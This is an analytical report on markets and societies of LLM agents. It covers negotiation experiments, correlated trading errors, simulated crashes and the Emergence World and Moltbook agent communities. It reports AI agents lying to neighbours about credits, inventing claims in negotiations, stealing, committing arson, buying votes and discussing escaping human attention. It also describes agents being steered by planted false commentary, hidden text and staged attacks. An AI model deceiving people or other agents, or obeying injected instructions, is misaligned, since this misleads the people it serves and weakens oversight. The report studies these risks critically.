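Telling an agent to be aggressive made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. The gap that remained after adjusting for this was small enough to be due to chance, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. These tests are weaker than the test of the models because participants chose their own instructions.

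### When everybody upgrades

Most of the price advantage comes out of someone else's pocket. Suppose the two price effects simply add up, and take two Haiku agents as the starting point:

| | Buyer has Haiku | Buyer has Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller has Haiku** | $0 | −$2.45 |
| **Seller has Opus** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Upgrading to a stronger model helps the side that does it, whichever model the other side has. But if both sides upgrade, the price changes by only 23 cents. If the stronger model costs more, both could then be worse off than if they had kept the cheaper one, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

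Better agents might still be worth the money if they found good trades that weaker ones miss. Opus users made two more deals on average than Haiku users, which could be a sign of this, or they may have got to the good deals first. Of the 782 deals across all four markets, 186 were in market A, where every agent was Opus. The other three markets averaged about 199, so Haiku agents don't seem to have reduced trade overall.

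*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with better agents could come to dominate people with worse ones. It lists two proposed remedies: a basic agent service for everybody, and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Credentials would keep trades on the diagonal of Project Deal's table, where neither side has much of an advantage. But they would also shrink the market for each group, making it harder to find a buyer for something like a broken bicycle.

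Agents differ in their preferences as well as their ability. On Kireyev's hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393, choosing from the same pairs of hotels. Larger models chose more consistently, but size didn't predict whether a model preferred a cheap room or a good one. Someone who wants a cheap room could therefore lose money by using an agent that prefers expensive ones, even if nobody outbargains it.

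### Why people may not notice a weaker agent

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06, both almost exactly at the midpoint of 4. Anthropic concludes that Haiku users didn't seem to notice their disadvantage.

The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because opposite complaints can cancel out. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, a Haiku user who paid too much for one item and sold another too cheaply would rate the first deal below 4 and the second above 4. The average could then be 4 even if people thought many of the deals were unfair.

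The rankings avoid this problem. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and 17 of them preferred what they got with Opus, a result that chance could easily produce. But at the usual 5% threshold, at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the sample was too small to detect a moderate preference.

A real customer would probably find it even harder to notice. These participants saw the results of all four markets before ranking them, but someone who sends one agent to one market never sees the price another agent would have got.

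### Which results can be compared

Anthropic didn't set out to test Magentic's predictions, and the two markets differ in almost every respect that matters for the results:

| | Magentic Marketplace | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| **What people want** | Generated, with a complete request | Learned from a short interview |
| **Who trades** | Customers with businesses | Colleagues with one another |
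| **How agents find each other** | Search results | Posts in a shared channel |
| **Measure of success** | Value minus price | Deals, prices and a survey |
| **How models compete** | In separate markets | Together in the same market |

Magentic and Project Deal both support the claim that LLM agents can find a partner, agree a price and close a deal without human help. Both also found that the choice of model affects the owner's result. A weak agent in Magentic loses welfare mostly by buying the wrong thing, while the loss measured in Project Deal was in price. Price has little influence on Magentic's score, so neither result confirms the size of the other.

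Anthropic didn't vary how many items the agents saw in Project Deal, so it didn't test the paradox of choice. It also had no planted instructions or fake reviews, so it can't show whether the models' resistance to manipulation carries over. Anthropic didn't report how often agents took the first offer. Several buyers bid for a ruby, so an agent could get more than one offer, but one anecdote can't establish a rate.

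First-proposal bias would be the easiest of these to check. Because the software gave agents turns in random order, who answered a post first was partly a matter of chance. Anthropic could count how often the first bidder got the item and compare the accepted bid with later ones. A stricter test of the simulation would be to feed the same interviews into Magentic Marketplace and publish the predicted prices and deals before opening the real market.

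### What real owners and goods brought out

Alice's agent has an exact description of what she wants, but real people leave things out. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Magentic's formula could give that purchase a perfect score, because it matched the request at an acceptable price. The request didn't mention the snowboard he owned, and a designer who generates customers from a list of wants has no reason to specify what those customers already own.

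Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) later measured how much agents miss about their owners' preferences. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents then traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they still knew too little about their owners.

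This suggests that a better interview might help people more than a better negotiator. Even so, when Anthropic re-ran the book market dozens of times with other models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the results of Project Deal, though both markets used only Claude.

Some trades also involved goods that a designer would be unlikely to list. One participant had told her agent to buy a gift for itself, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Another agent offered a free day with its owner's dog, and the outing took place. The agent it was negotiating with made up a claim that it was busy moving into a new home. This did no harm, but a similar invention about a product's condition could mislead a buyer.

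### What a group of colleagues leaves out

The participants were volunteers who worked for Anthropic, which made the agents, and they would meet their trading partners again at work. One asked his agent to make sure that people saw him as nice. Anthropic had promised that the agreed exchanges would take place, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often strangers would fail to deliver. None of the participants was running a business, and Anthropic provided their $100 budgets. The 46% who said they would pay for such a service are therefore a poor guide to demand elsewhere.

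Colleagues also have little reason to exploit one another's agents. In CAVEAT, ordinary sales techniques made agents miss the best product most of the time, which gives some idea of what a seller with a reason to exploit agents could do.

Every agent was also a Claude model. The agent buying the ping-pong balls introduced itself as Claude, and the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Agents from the same developer may also share manners and bargaining habits, which could make deals easier to reach. As with the groups of identical fishermen, their success with each other is weak evidence of how they would do with agents from other developers.

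## Trading agents that make the same mistakes together

Similarity may have helped the agents in Project Deal, but in a financial market similar agents can cause trouble even if each one trades well. A share price reflects many traders' estimates of what the share is worth, and one trader's mistake matters little if others make mistakes in the opposite direction. But traders with similar models may all make mistakes in the same direction.

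### How errors add up

Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a share, and the price settles at the average estimate. Each agent's error averages zero and has variance s², the average of the squared error. The correlation between any two agents' errors is r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

The average error is (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N)/N. Squaring the sum in brackets gives N squares, such as e₁², which average s² each. It also gives N(N − 1) products of two different agents' errors, such as e₁e₂, which average rs² each. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

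[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] ÷ N² = s²(1/N + (1 − 1/N)r).

As N grows, this approaches rs², and no number of extra agents can push it lower. Here are two groups of 100 agents:

| | s² | r | Variance of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weaker agents** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| **Better agents** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

Each of the better agents has half the error variance of a weaker agent, but the better group's average has four times the error variance of the weaker group's average. With s² at 0.5, the better group does worse once r exceeds about 0.21, so its agents don't have to be nearly identical.

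### Whether stronger models agree more

These numbers are invented. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models follow this pattern. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and asked each model how it would trade. The scenarios varied the gap between the price and the share's true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. For each model, the researchers removed the part of the trade that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

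The remainders were more strongly correlated in pairs of models that scored higher on general tests of ability. Together, ability and whether both models came from the same company accounted for 47–58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test. Coming from the same company made no significant difference by itself, so a market whose traders buy models from several suppliers may be less diverse than it looks.

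A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and the floor, rs², was 0.010, which implies a correlation r of about 0.48. Averaging eight independent models would cut the variance to 0.0026, but for eight models with this correlation, the formula gives 0.011.

This is good evidence that models' trades are correlated, but weaker evidence that better models make a group worse. The second claim requires rs² to rise with ability, and Ross and colleagues report only that r does. Each model also appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could have a large influence on the result. And the remainder isn't always a mistake, since two models that both respond sensibly to the same analyst's opinion would count as correlated.

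### Replacing random traders with language models

Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for a single stock over 100 rounds. The stock's true value starts at 100, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66. Some of the traders are noise traders, which buy and sell at random. The others are LLM agents, which see recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise signal of the true value. The price rises when traders buy more than they sell.

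The researchers replaced a growing share of the noise traders with LLM agents, using one model per market and five runs per condition. Their main measure of stability was the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. It fell steadily as the share of LLM agents rose, whichever model they ran on. The table shows markets with LLM agents only:

| | Score on a general test (MMLU-Pro) | Shares ordered per point of mispricing | Tracking error |
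|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite** | 72% | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 80% | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 88% | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable model, left the largest pricing error. Ross and colleagues attribute the models' ranking to caution, although it resembles the effect in the paper's title. Sonnet placed smaller orders when the price was wrong, so the price took longer to correct.

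### When every trader reads the same false story

In another experiment, every agent received the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. In one version, the comments were generic and gave conflicting signals. The LLM agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did, so receiving the same information did no harm in itself.

In the other version, all eight comments claimed that the value signal was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. If the true value jumps to 120 while the price is still 100, an agent that believes the comments puts the value at 96 or less, so it sells when it should buy.

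Under false commentary, the tracking error rose with the share of LLM agents, and in a market of only LLM agents it was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders. Every order had pushed the price towards the true value under mixed commentary, but under false commentary only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. Volatility, or how much the price fluctuates, rose with the share of LLM agents under both kinds of commentary. Some of that is healthy, because a price has to move when the true value does.

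The result shows how much damage a shared false belief can do, but it doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. The agents were also partly obeying an instruction, like the customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace that followed hidden text. In a cleaner test, each agent would get its own misleading comments, too optimistic for half of the agents and too pessimistic for the rest. If the price then stayed close to the true value, the damage would come from the agents making the same mistake.

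### When mixing models helps

Differences between sellers sometimes weakened collusion in the pricing experiments, so a mixture of models might also protect a financial market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this with three newer models. The researchers measured how each model traded in 108 situations, then simulated up to 800 agents that bought and sold with the measured probabilities. Each agent started with 300 shares and made a trading decision every four minutes. Other traders bought whenever the price was below the true value of $100 and sold whenever it was above.

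A large outside sale, similar in size to one in 2010, pushes the price down by 9.2% if there are no agents. With 400 agents, the largest fall was:

| Model the agents follow | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 9.2% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 10.8% |
| **DeepSeek V4 Flash** | 17.3% |
| **All three, mixed** | 12.8% |

DeepSeek tended to sell after a large fall if its position was losing money, which pushed the price down further. Luna never traded on price changes alone. The mixed result is close to 12.4%, the average of the three single-model results, so the mixture seems to have helped because it contained fewer DeepSeek agents, with no added benefit from variety.

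Mixing models didn't help when they shared a weakness. After a false headline about an investigation into the company, all three models usually sold everything they held. With 400 agents, the price then fell by at least 5% in every run, whether the agents followed one model or three.

Other differences raised the number of agents needed for a crash. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents five investor personalities, such as a cautious retiree and a day trader, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in 4% of false-headline runs instead of over 90%. But 400 agents crashed it every time. *Representation Homogeneity and Systemic Instability in AI-Dominated Financial Markets* (2026), a theoretical paper, similarly concludes that instability can begin before agents become identical, because their differences provide only a limited buffer.

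### The Flash Crash of 2010

Automated traders have already disrupted a real market. On 6 May 2010, US share prices were falling because of worries about European debt. The S&P 500 was down 4.35% at 2:40 pm and 8.58% by about 2:45, according to slides from a joint meeting of the two US market regulators (SEC and CFTC, 2010). The rebound began when the futures exchange's software paused trading.

The official inquiry, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), focused on a program that sold 75,000 futures contracts on the index, worth about $4.1 billion. In the passages that Mother Jones (2010) quotes, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, began passing the same contracts to one another, which raised the volume.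 If volume doubles from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, such a program doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800, even though there are no more real buyers than before.

The regulators' staff could establish the order of events and who had sold the most, but they couldn't rerun the afternoon without the program to see whether prices would have crashed anyway. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), objected that the program's contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and that the market was already falling. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The two commissions took no position on their staff's findings.

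Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules failing together. The official account only partly supports this, because the selling program and the high-frequency traders followed very different rules. The crash is better evidence that automated traders can trigger reactions in one another within minutes, although none of these traders was a language model.

### Agents that learn from losses

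The agents in these two simulated markets don't learn from experience. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares investors that learn with investors that don't. Each investor in a fund chooses whether to withdraw its money. If too many withdraw, the fund fails and the investors that stayed get nothing.

Investors that used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments, all withdrew even when the fund was strong. An investor that stays when the fund fails lowers its estimate of the value of staying. It then withdraws for a small but certain payment, so it gets no new experience of staying that could correct the estimate.

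LLM investors never withdrew from a strong fund. When the fund was of middling strength, copies of the same model with identical prompts made different choices. In that range it is reasonable to do whatever the other investors do, but the prompt gave no reason to expect them to stay or to leave. The copies agreed more when each received its own imprecise information about the fund. How closely agents agree therefore depends on the situation as well as on the model.

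Agents can also make the same mistake without imitating one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic experiments on herding, in which people see others' choices and may follow the crowd. Language models relied more on their own information than people do, though prompts that guided them to maximise profit could make them herd. This is reassuring about bubbles that grow by imitation, but less so if the agents' own information is wrong in the same way.

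### Loss limits, trading halts and people

Limits on capital can make agents act alike. Ross and colleagues' agents all started with the same cash and shares, so they reached their limits at about the same time and reacted similarly. Real firms have different resources, so some of the agents' correlation probably comes from the market's design.

Wang and Saxena tested several safeguards on the 2010-sized crash with 400 DeepSeek agents:

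| Safeguard | Largest fall |
|---|---|
| **None** | 17.3% |
| **The pause that US exchanges use for large shares** | 12.9% |
| **Agents stop trading after a 3% loss** | 9.2% |
| **Agents' new orders freeze after a sharp drop** | 9.2% |

The last two remove the agents' whole contribution to the crash. The exchange's pause removes less of it because it compares the price with the average price over the past five minutes, which also falls.

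The effect of a loss limit depends on what agents do when they reach it. When agents were set to sell their shares after a 3% loss, rather than just stop trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Lenders who demand repayment as prices fall could force sales in the same way, so agents trading with borrowed money might make a crash much worse.

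Freezing orders also has a drawback. In an hour with no shock, it halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. The good results also depend on other traders continuing to buy below $100 however frightening the fall, and real buyers may not.

Neither market includes a person who can step in. After the false headline, all the agents' orders arrived within about four minutes, which would leave a person little time to investigate. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human to check every action is unlikely to be realistic. She suggested considering a switch that could limit or stop trading across a whole market. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), Brunnermeier proposes separating markets so that some can fall back on people.

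### What central banks do with such simulations

Central banks have begun to build these simulations, but so far only for research. In April 2026, the Bank of England replied to a parliamentary committee that wanted AI-specific stress tests. Its letter, Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), describes work with other countries to simulate when AI traders might herd. According to the letter, financial firms had not yet adopted AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system.

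In June the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced a project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Later that month, Breeden said the Bank of England was still experimenting with the method. In November the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that relying on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour, as CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports. No regulator seems to have based a rule on a simulation of trading agents yet.

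Replaying past crises can be a poor test of trading agents because the models may remember them. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false news tweet from 2013 that had briefly sent US shares down. When the text included Barack Obama's name, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 incident or called the tweet a hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96% of cases.

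## Agent societies left to run: Emergence World and Moltbook

The simulated traders had one job and worked in short sessions. Some researchers instead leave agents running in a simulated world for days or weeks and record what they do. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town, each run with ten LLM agents for up to 15 days. The researchers work for Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agent systems for businesses. The closest live counterpart is Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where AI agents are supposed to write the posts and people are only supposed to watch.

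### Smallville and Project Sid

The first well-known town of this kind was Smallville, which Park and colleagues built at Stanford in 2023 for 25 agents. Each agent kept a record of what it had seen, scored the entries by importance, and regularly drew conclusions from them. The agents made friends and met at a pub. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) recounts that they asked one another out on dates when a researcher suggested a Valentine's Day party. In 2024 the start-up Altera put over a thousand agents into Minecraft, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026). In this experiment, called Project Sid, agents took up different occupations and spread a religion.

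Both experiments were short. Akkil and colleagues report that Smallville ran for one to seven simulated days and Project Sid for four hours. Each also used models from a single company, so neither could show what happens when agents built on different companies' models share a town.

### Energy, credits and votes

The town in Emergence World has more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Its clock and weather follow New York's, and the agents can read real news and search the internet. They act only through tools, which are commands that the software carries out, such as walking home, sending a message or writing a blog post. There are more than 120 tools, and many work only at a particular location.

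Each agent's energy falls constantly, and an agent that runs out dies. To recharge, an agent has to go home and spend compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent work at regular contests, where the others vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also ask for gifts or steal. A theft takes all of the victim's credits, up to ten.

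Any agent can propose a law, and it passes once 70% of the agents support it. In a town of ten, the proposer and six others are enough. A separate language model then carries out the decision, which can add a rule, register a new tool or delete an agent.

The agents also need to remember what happened last week, so the software logs events and conversations for them. They write diaries and label their relationships with one another, using labels such as "rival" or "best friend". An agent can therefore retaliate for something another agent did days earlier. Players in CoopEval couldn't do this because they saw only the last three rounds.

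### Crimes that the software allows

The town's rules forbid violence, theft and arson, but the software provides a tool for each. Arson closes a building for four hours and forces everyone out. Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas and see how the agents would respond.

Some of the rules were ambiguous. Akkil and colleagues list deception and hoarding among the prohibited acts, but the rules they print forbid neither, and they later say that lying breaks no explicit rule. The prompt tells agents that they can raise their "influence", one of the four needs they must maintain, by punching or intimidating others, but also says that physical violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool calls it an extreme criminal act, to be used "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent could read that as a ban or as guidance on when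 its character should commit arson.

### Five towns with the same starting conditions

In four towns, all ten agents ran on the same model. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Grok agents and three Gemini agents. The crime figures come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a web article about the study:

| Model | Alive at the end | Recorded crimes |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 10 | 0 |
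| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 10 | 683 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 0 | 183 |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 0 | 2 |
| **Mixed** | 3 | 352 |

The Grok agents were all dead within about four days, and the GPT-5-mini agents within seven. The other towns suggest that Grok's crimes didn't cause its extinction. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026), a report in Fortune, mentions the two together in its headline, as if one had led to the other. The ten Grok agents lived for at most 40 agent-days in total, so they committed at least 4.6 crimes per agent per day. Gemini's rate over 15 days was also about 4.6, and every Gemini agent survived. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes and died because they didn't take the actions that would have kept them alive.

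The crime rate is therefore a poor measure of whether a group of agents can look after itself. The two failures also need different remedies. Reminding agents to recharge might have saved the GPT-5-mini town, but it wouldn't have stopped the arson in the Gemini town.

### Lies and quick votes in the peaceful town

The crime count also leaves out anything an agent does by talking. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model read all 70,489 recorded actions and flag possible lies, which they then checked against the town's records. In a typical lie, an agent told several neighbours that it had no credits and would shut down unless somebody sent one, when the records showed that it still had credits.

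The Claude town had no crimes, but it had 18 confirmed lies of this kind, the most of any town. The mixed town had seven, the Grok town four and the Gemini town three. The comparison is rough because a message to five neighbours counts as five lies, and all ten Claude agents survived the full run, which gave them more time to send such messages.

The language model's accusations of deception needed checking against the records, which confirmed only 12 of the 28 it made in the mixed town. Some of the others were against agents that had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. Vote buying also looked worse in the transcripts than in the records. Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns.

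The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour. Emergence AI sees this as a sign of rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had backed it. The average proposal got 5.7 votes, so voting may often have closed before an opponent reached the town hall. Measuring real agreement would require keeping each vote open for a fixed time.

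### Why a Claude agent stole

The study's best-known finding is that Claude agents followed the rules when they were only with each other, but broke them in groups that included agents running on other models. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the agents around it.

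All the evidence for this in Claude's case comes from one agent on one day. Kade, one of the two Claude agents in the mixed town, broke the rules three times in 4,122 actions, all on day 10. It threatened a Gemini agent called Flora once and stole from Flora twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and burned the library twice. Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules in about 4,000 actions.

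In the all-Claude town, Kade had broken no rules in 1,826 actions. That is less than half as many actions, so chance could explain the difference. If Kade's underlying rate was the same in both towns, the expected number of violations in the Claude town would be

3 × 1,826/4,122 ≈ 1.3.

If violations happen independently, the probability of seeing none is e^(−1.3), or about 27%. But these three violations were part of a single quarrel. If the quarrel counts as one event, the expected number is 0.44 and the probability of seeing none is 64%. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although they also had no arsonist living near them.

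That suggests Kade may have been retaliating rather than learning a norm of stealing. An agent that had learned such a norm might steal from anybody, whereas Kade acted only against the agent that had burned its home. Tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments, also defects only against a player that has just defected. Someone who employs an agent might still not want it to retaliate by stealing, but a developer could test for this without a mixed population, by having a simple program burn down the agent's home.

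Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the town with an arsonist that attacks only other agents' homes. If the Claude agents still began to steal, they would be copying what they saw. If they stole only after losing their own homes, retaliation would be the better explanation.

The lying figures also don't support the idea that Claude agents picked up bad habits from their neighbours. The ten agents in the Claude town told 18 confirmed lies, or 1.8 each, while the two Claude agents in the mixed town told none. The numbers are too small to show that mixed company made them more honest.

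### What mixing did to the other models

The largest change was in the other direction, among Grok agents, which broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with each other and in 0.4% when they lived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues attribute this drop to restraint by a surrounding majority that rarely broke the rules, but elsewhere in the paper they say the Claude agents faced a majority that often did. In fact, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 91% of the violations counted in the mixed town, so most of the other residents rarely broke the rules.

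The Grok agents may have been more peaceful in the mixed town partly because of their roles. Every town had the same ten characters in the same roles. In the all-Grok town, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist were in the middle of the first day's fights. In the mixed town, those two characters ran on Gemini, and the three Grok agents were a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would separate the effect of the roles from the effect of mixing models.

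One character, Kade, broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town, but in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town. The model therefore makes a large difference to rule-breaking even when the role stays the same, though Kade's neighbours also changed.

Another way to look for an effect of mixing is to ask what the mixed town would have looked like if every agent had behaved as it did among its own kind. The single-model towns had 68.3 crimes per Gemini agent, 18.3 per Grok agent, 0.2 per GPT-5-mini agent and none per Claude agent. For the mixed population, that gives

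3 × 68.3 + 3 × 18.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0 ≈ 260 crimes.

The web article reports 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also gives two figures for Flora's fires, 28 and 56. The prediction falls between the two totals, so it isn't clear whether mixing raised or lowered the amount of crime. On the same assumption, the two Claude and three Gemini agents should have survived, but only three agents did. Two extra deaths in one reported run are weak evidence that mixing made survival harder.

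Crime in the mixed town levelled off in the second week. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but according to the web article, the levelling off coincided with the deaths of seven of the ten agents. Total crime could have levelled off because fewer agents were left to commit it, so crimes per living agent would be a more useful measure.

### How much came from the prompts

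Some of the jobs made conflict likely. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations suggested as one way to do so. Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was instructed to take what it could. In the Grok town, the two were exchanging punches within hours. Anchor's instructions called complacency the enemy, and as it hit Blackbox it announced that it would "punch the complacency out".

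Prompts also explain some of the kinder behaviour. Lovely built a brick monument to agents that had died, which Akkil and colleagues count among the constructive behaviours that short tests would miss. The monument was inventive, but it served a goal set by Lovely's prompt, which gave it the job of preserving the town's shared history and creating rituals.

Every town had the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes and Claude's committed none. But models may interpret the same prompt differently. One may treat the town as a story and play a violent character with enthusiasm, while another may treat the instructions as a real request with real victims. Both could still behave identically as a company's purchasing agent, where nobody has asked them to play a character. Whether the agents believed anything was at stake is part of the wider problem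 of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

Researchers could measure the effect of the prompts by changing the text while keeping the same models. One town might have the same tools with neutral job descriptions, and another might drop the phrase about revenge and chaos. Sajja and Zimmermann ran this kind of test with contracts and found that telling the models not to be the first to break an agreement reduced breaches. Akkil and colleagues published their prompts, so other researchers could run the comparison.

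### Repeated runs and the need for two weeks

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times, but they don't give the number of runs and they report only one per town. They say the overall pattern stayed the same across runs, though the numbers varied. That is enough to take the broad contrasts seriously, since a difference between no crimes and 683 is unlikely to disappear in a rerun, but it isn't enough to rely on the finding about Kade. One quarrel could easily be missing from the next run, and they don't say in how many of the mixed runs a Claude agent broke a rule.

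The researchers make no statistical claims about which model is best, and they present their observations as illustrations of what the platform can reveal rather than as causal claims. They also acknowledge using fast, cheap models because running ten agents for two weeks is expensive, so the results provide little evidence about each company's strongest model.

The length of the run is meant to be the main advantage over ordinary tests. According to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the researchers attribute the crimes to the time the agents had to develop their own personalities. The Grok town doesn't fit that explanation, because five agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and a one-day test would have caught them. The longer run did matter for Claude, because the language model that read the logs first flagged the Claude town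 on day 10, the same day as Kade's thefts in the mixed town.

In Shaastra, Deepak Akkil says that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. The agents may be influencing one another, but agents in the same place also react to the same events. If a fire at the library makes five agents angry, they may all start fights without copying one another. To test whether one agent's act caused the next, researchers could restart the town from a saved copy, remove the first hug or punch, and see whether the later ones still happen. This would be a much better use of the saved data than comparing rates.

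### The second experiment

Emergence AI started a second round on 29 June 2026 with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes seven single-model towns and a mixed one. This time the researchers also staged three attacks:

| Day | What the agents received |
|---|---|
| **4** | Messages offering free credits to anyone who ran a piece of code |
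| **10** | A false notice that human lawmakers planned to shut the town down |
| **13** | A search tool, openly described as hacked, for reading others' private diaries |

Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that the Grok town again ended on day four, when the agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. This strengthens the first result because the second run used a newer version of the model. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents in another town believed false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the group.

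The staged attacks are an improvement because the researchers know exactly what happened and when. But to measure the effect of an attack, they would need a matching town without the attack. Without one, a change after day 10 could be due to the false notice or to ten days of living together.

The agents' language also changed over the two weeks. GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their words, while Gemini agents became wordier and used more jargon. Actualno quotes the company's chief executive, Satya Nitta, as saying there is clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent, but the change in language alone isn't enough to show that. People who work together develop abbreviations without wanting to hide anything, and agents that reread their own messages may exaggerate their habits. It would be better evidence of concealment if agents wrote more obscurely when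 they believed people were reading.

### The company's case for verified safeguards

In Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*, Nitta concludes from the first experiment that no amount of guardrails within the model will keep such systems predictable. He calls for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software can't do certain things. Emergence AI builds agents for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading customers that the model alone isn't enough.

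Part of the argument is sound. If the software had refused every request to start a fire, there would have been no fires, whichever model the agents ran on. Akkil and colleagues already use such checks to stop agents voting outside the town hall. Similarly, a bank can depend more on software that blocks transfers above a fixed sum than on an instruction telling agents not to make them.

But the experiment didn't compare towns with and without these safeguards, so it can't show how well they work where the answer isn't obvious. The 18 lies in the Claude town were all sent in ordinary messages. A checker could compare "I have no credits" with the sender's account, but it couldn't check most claims agents make to each other this way. The Claude town is also evidence that the choice of model matters, since its agents had the same violent tools for 15 days and never used them.

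### From a closed town to a live network

AI Village, run by the British non-profit AI Digest, is closer to real life because its 15 agents each have a computer and work on shared projects on the real internet. When Shaastra described it in June 2026, it had been running for 435 days, four hours a day. At the end of each session, every agent adds a summary to a document that serves as its memory. Adam Binksmith, a co-founder, compares the village to an ecosystem that an anthropologist could visit, and doesn't present it as a controlled experiment.

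Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 with even less control over the agents than AI Village, whose organisers at least know who the agents are. Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments and votes. Many early members ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act on its owner's computer. An owner gave the agent a link to Moltbook's instructions, and the agent signed up and came back every few hours to read and post.

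Within days, agents seemed to be founding religions and discussing how to escape human attention. An article from Liverpool Hope University describes agents on a network of this kind trading "digital drugs" (prompts meant to alter another agent's behaviour) and trying to steal one another's passwords for online services. According to the article, such behaviour probably emerges partly from the interaction and partly repeats stories in the training data. The models were trained on decades of science fiction about AI, and a social network for machines is an obvious cue to produce more of it.

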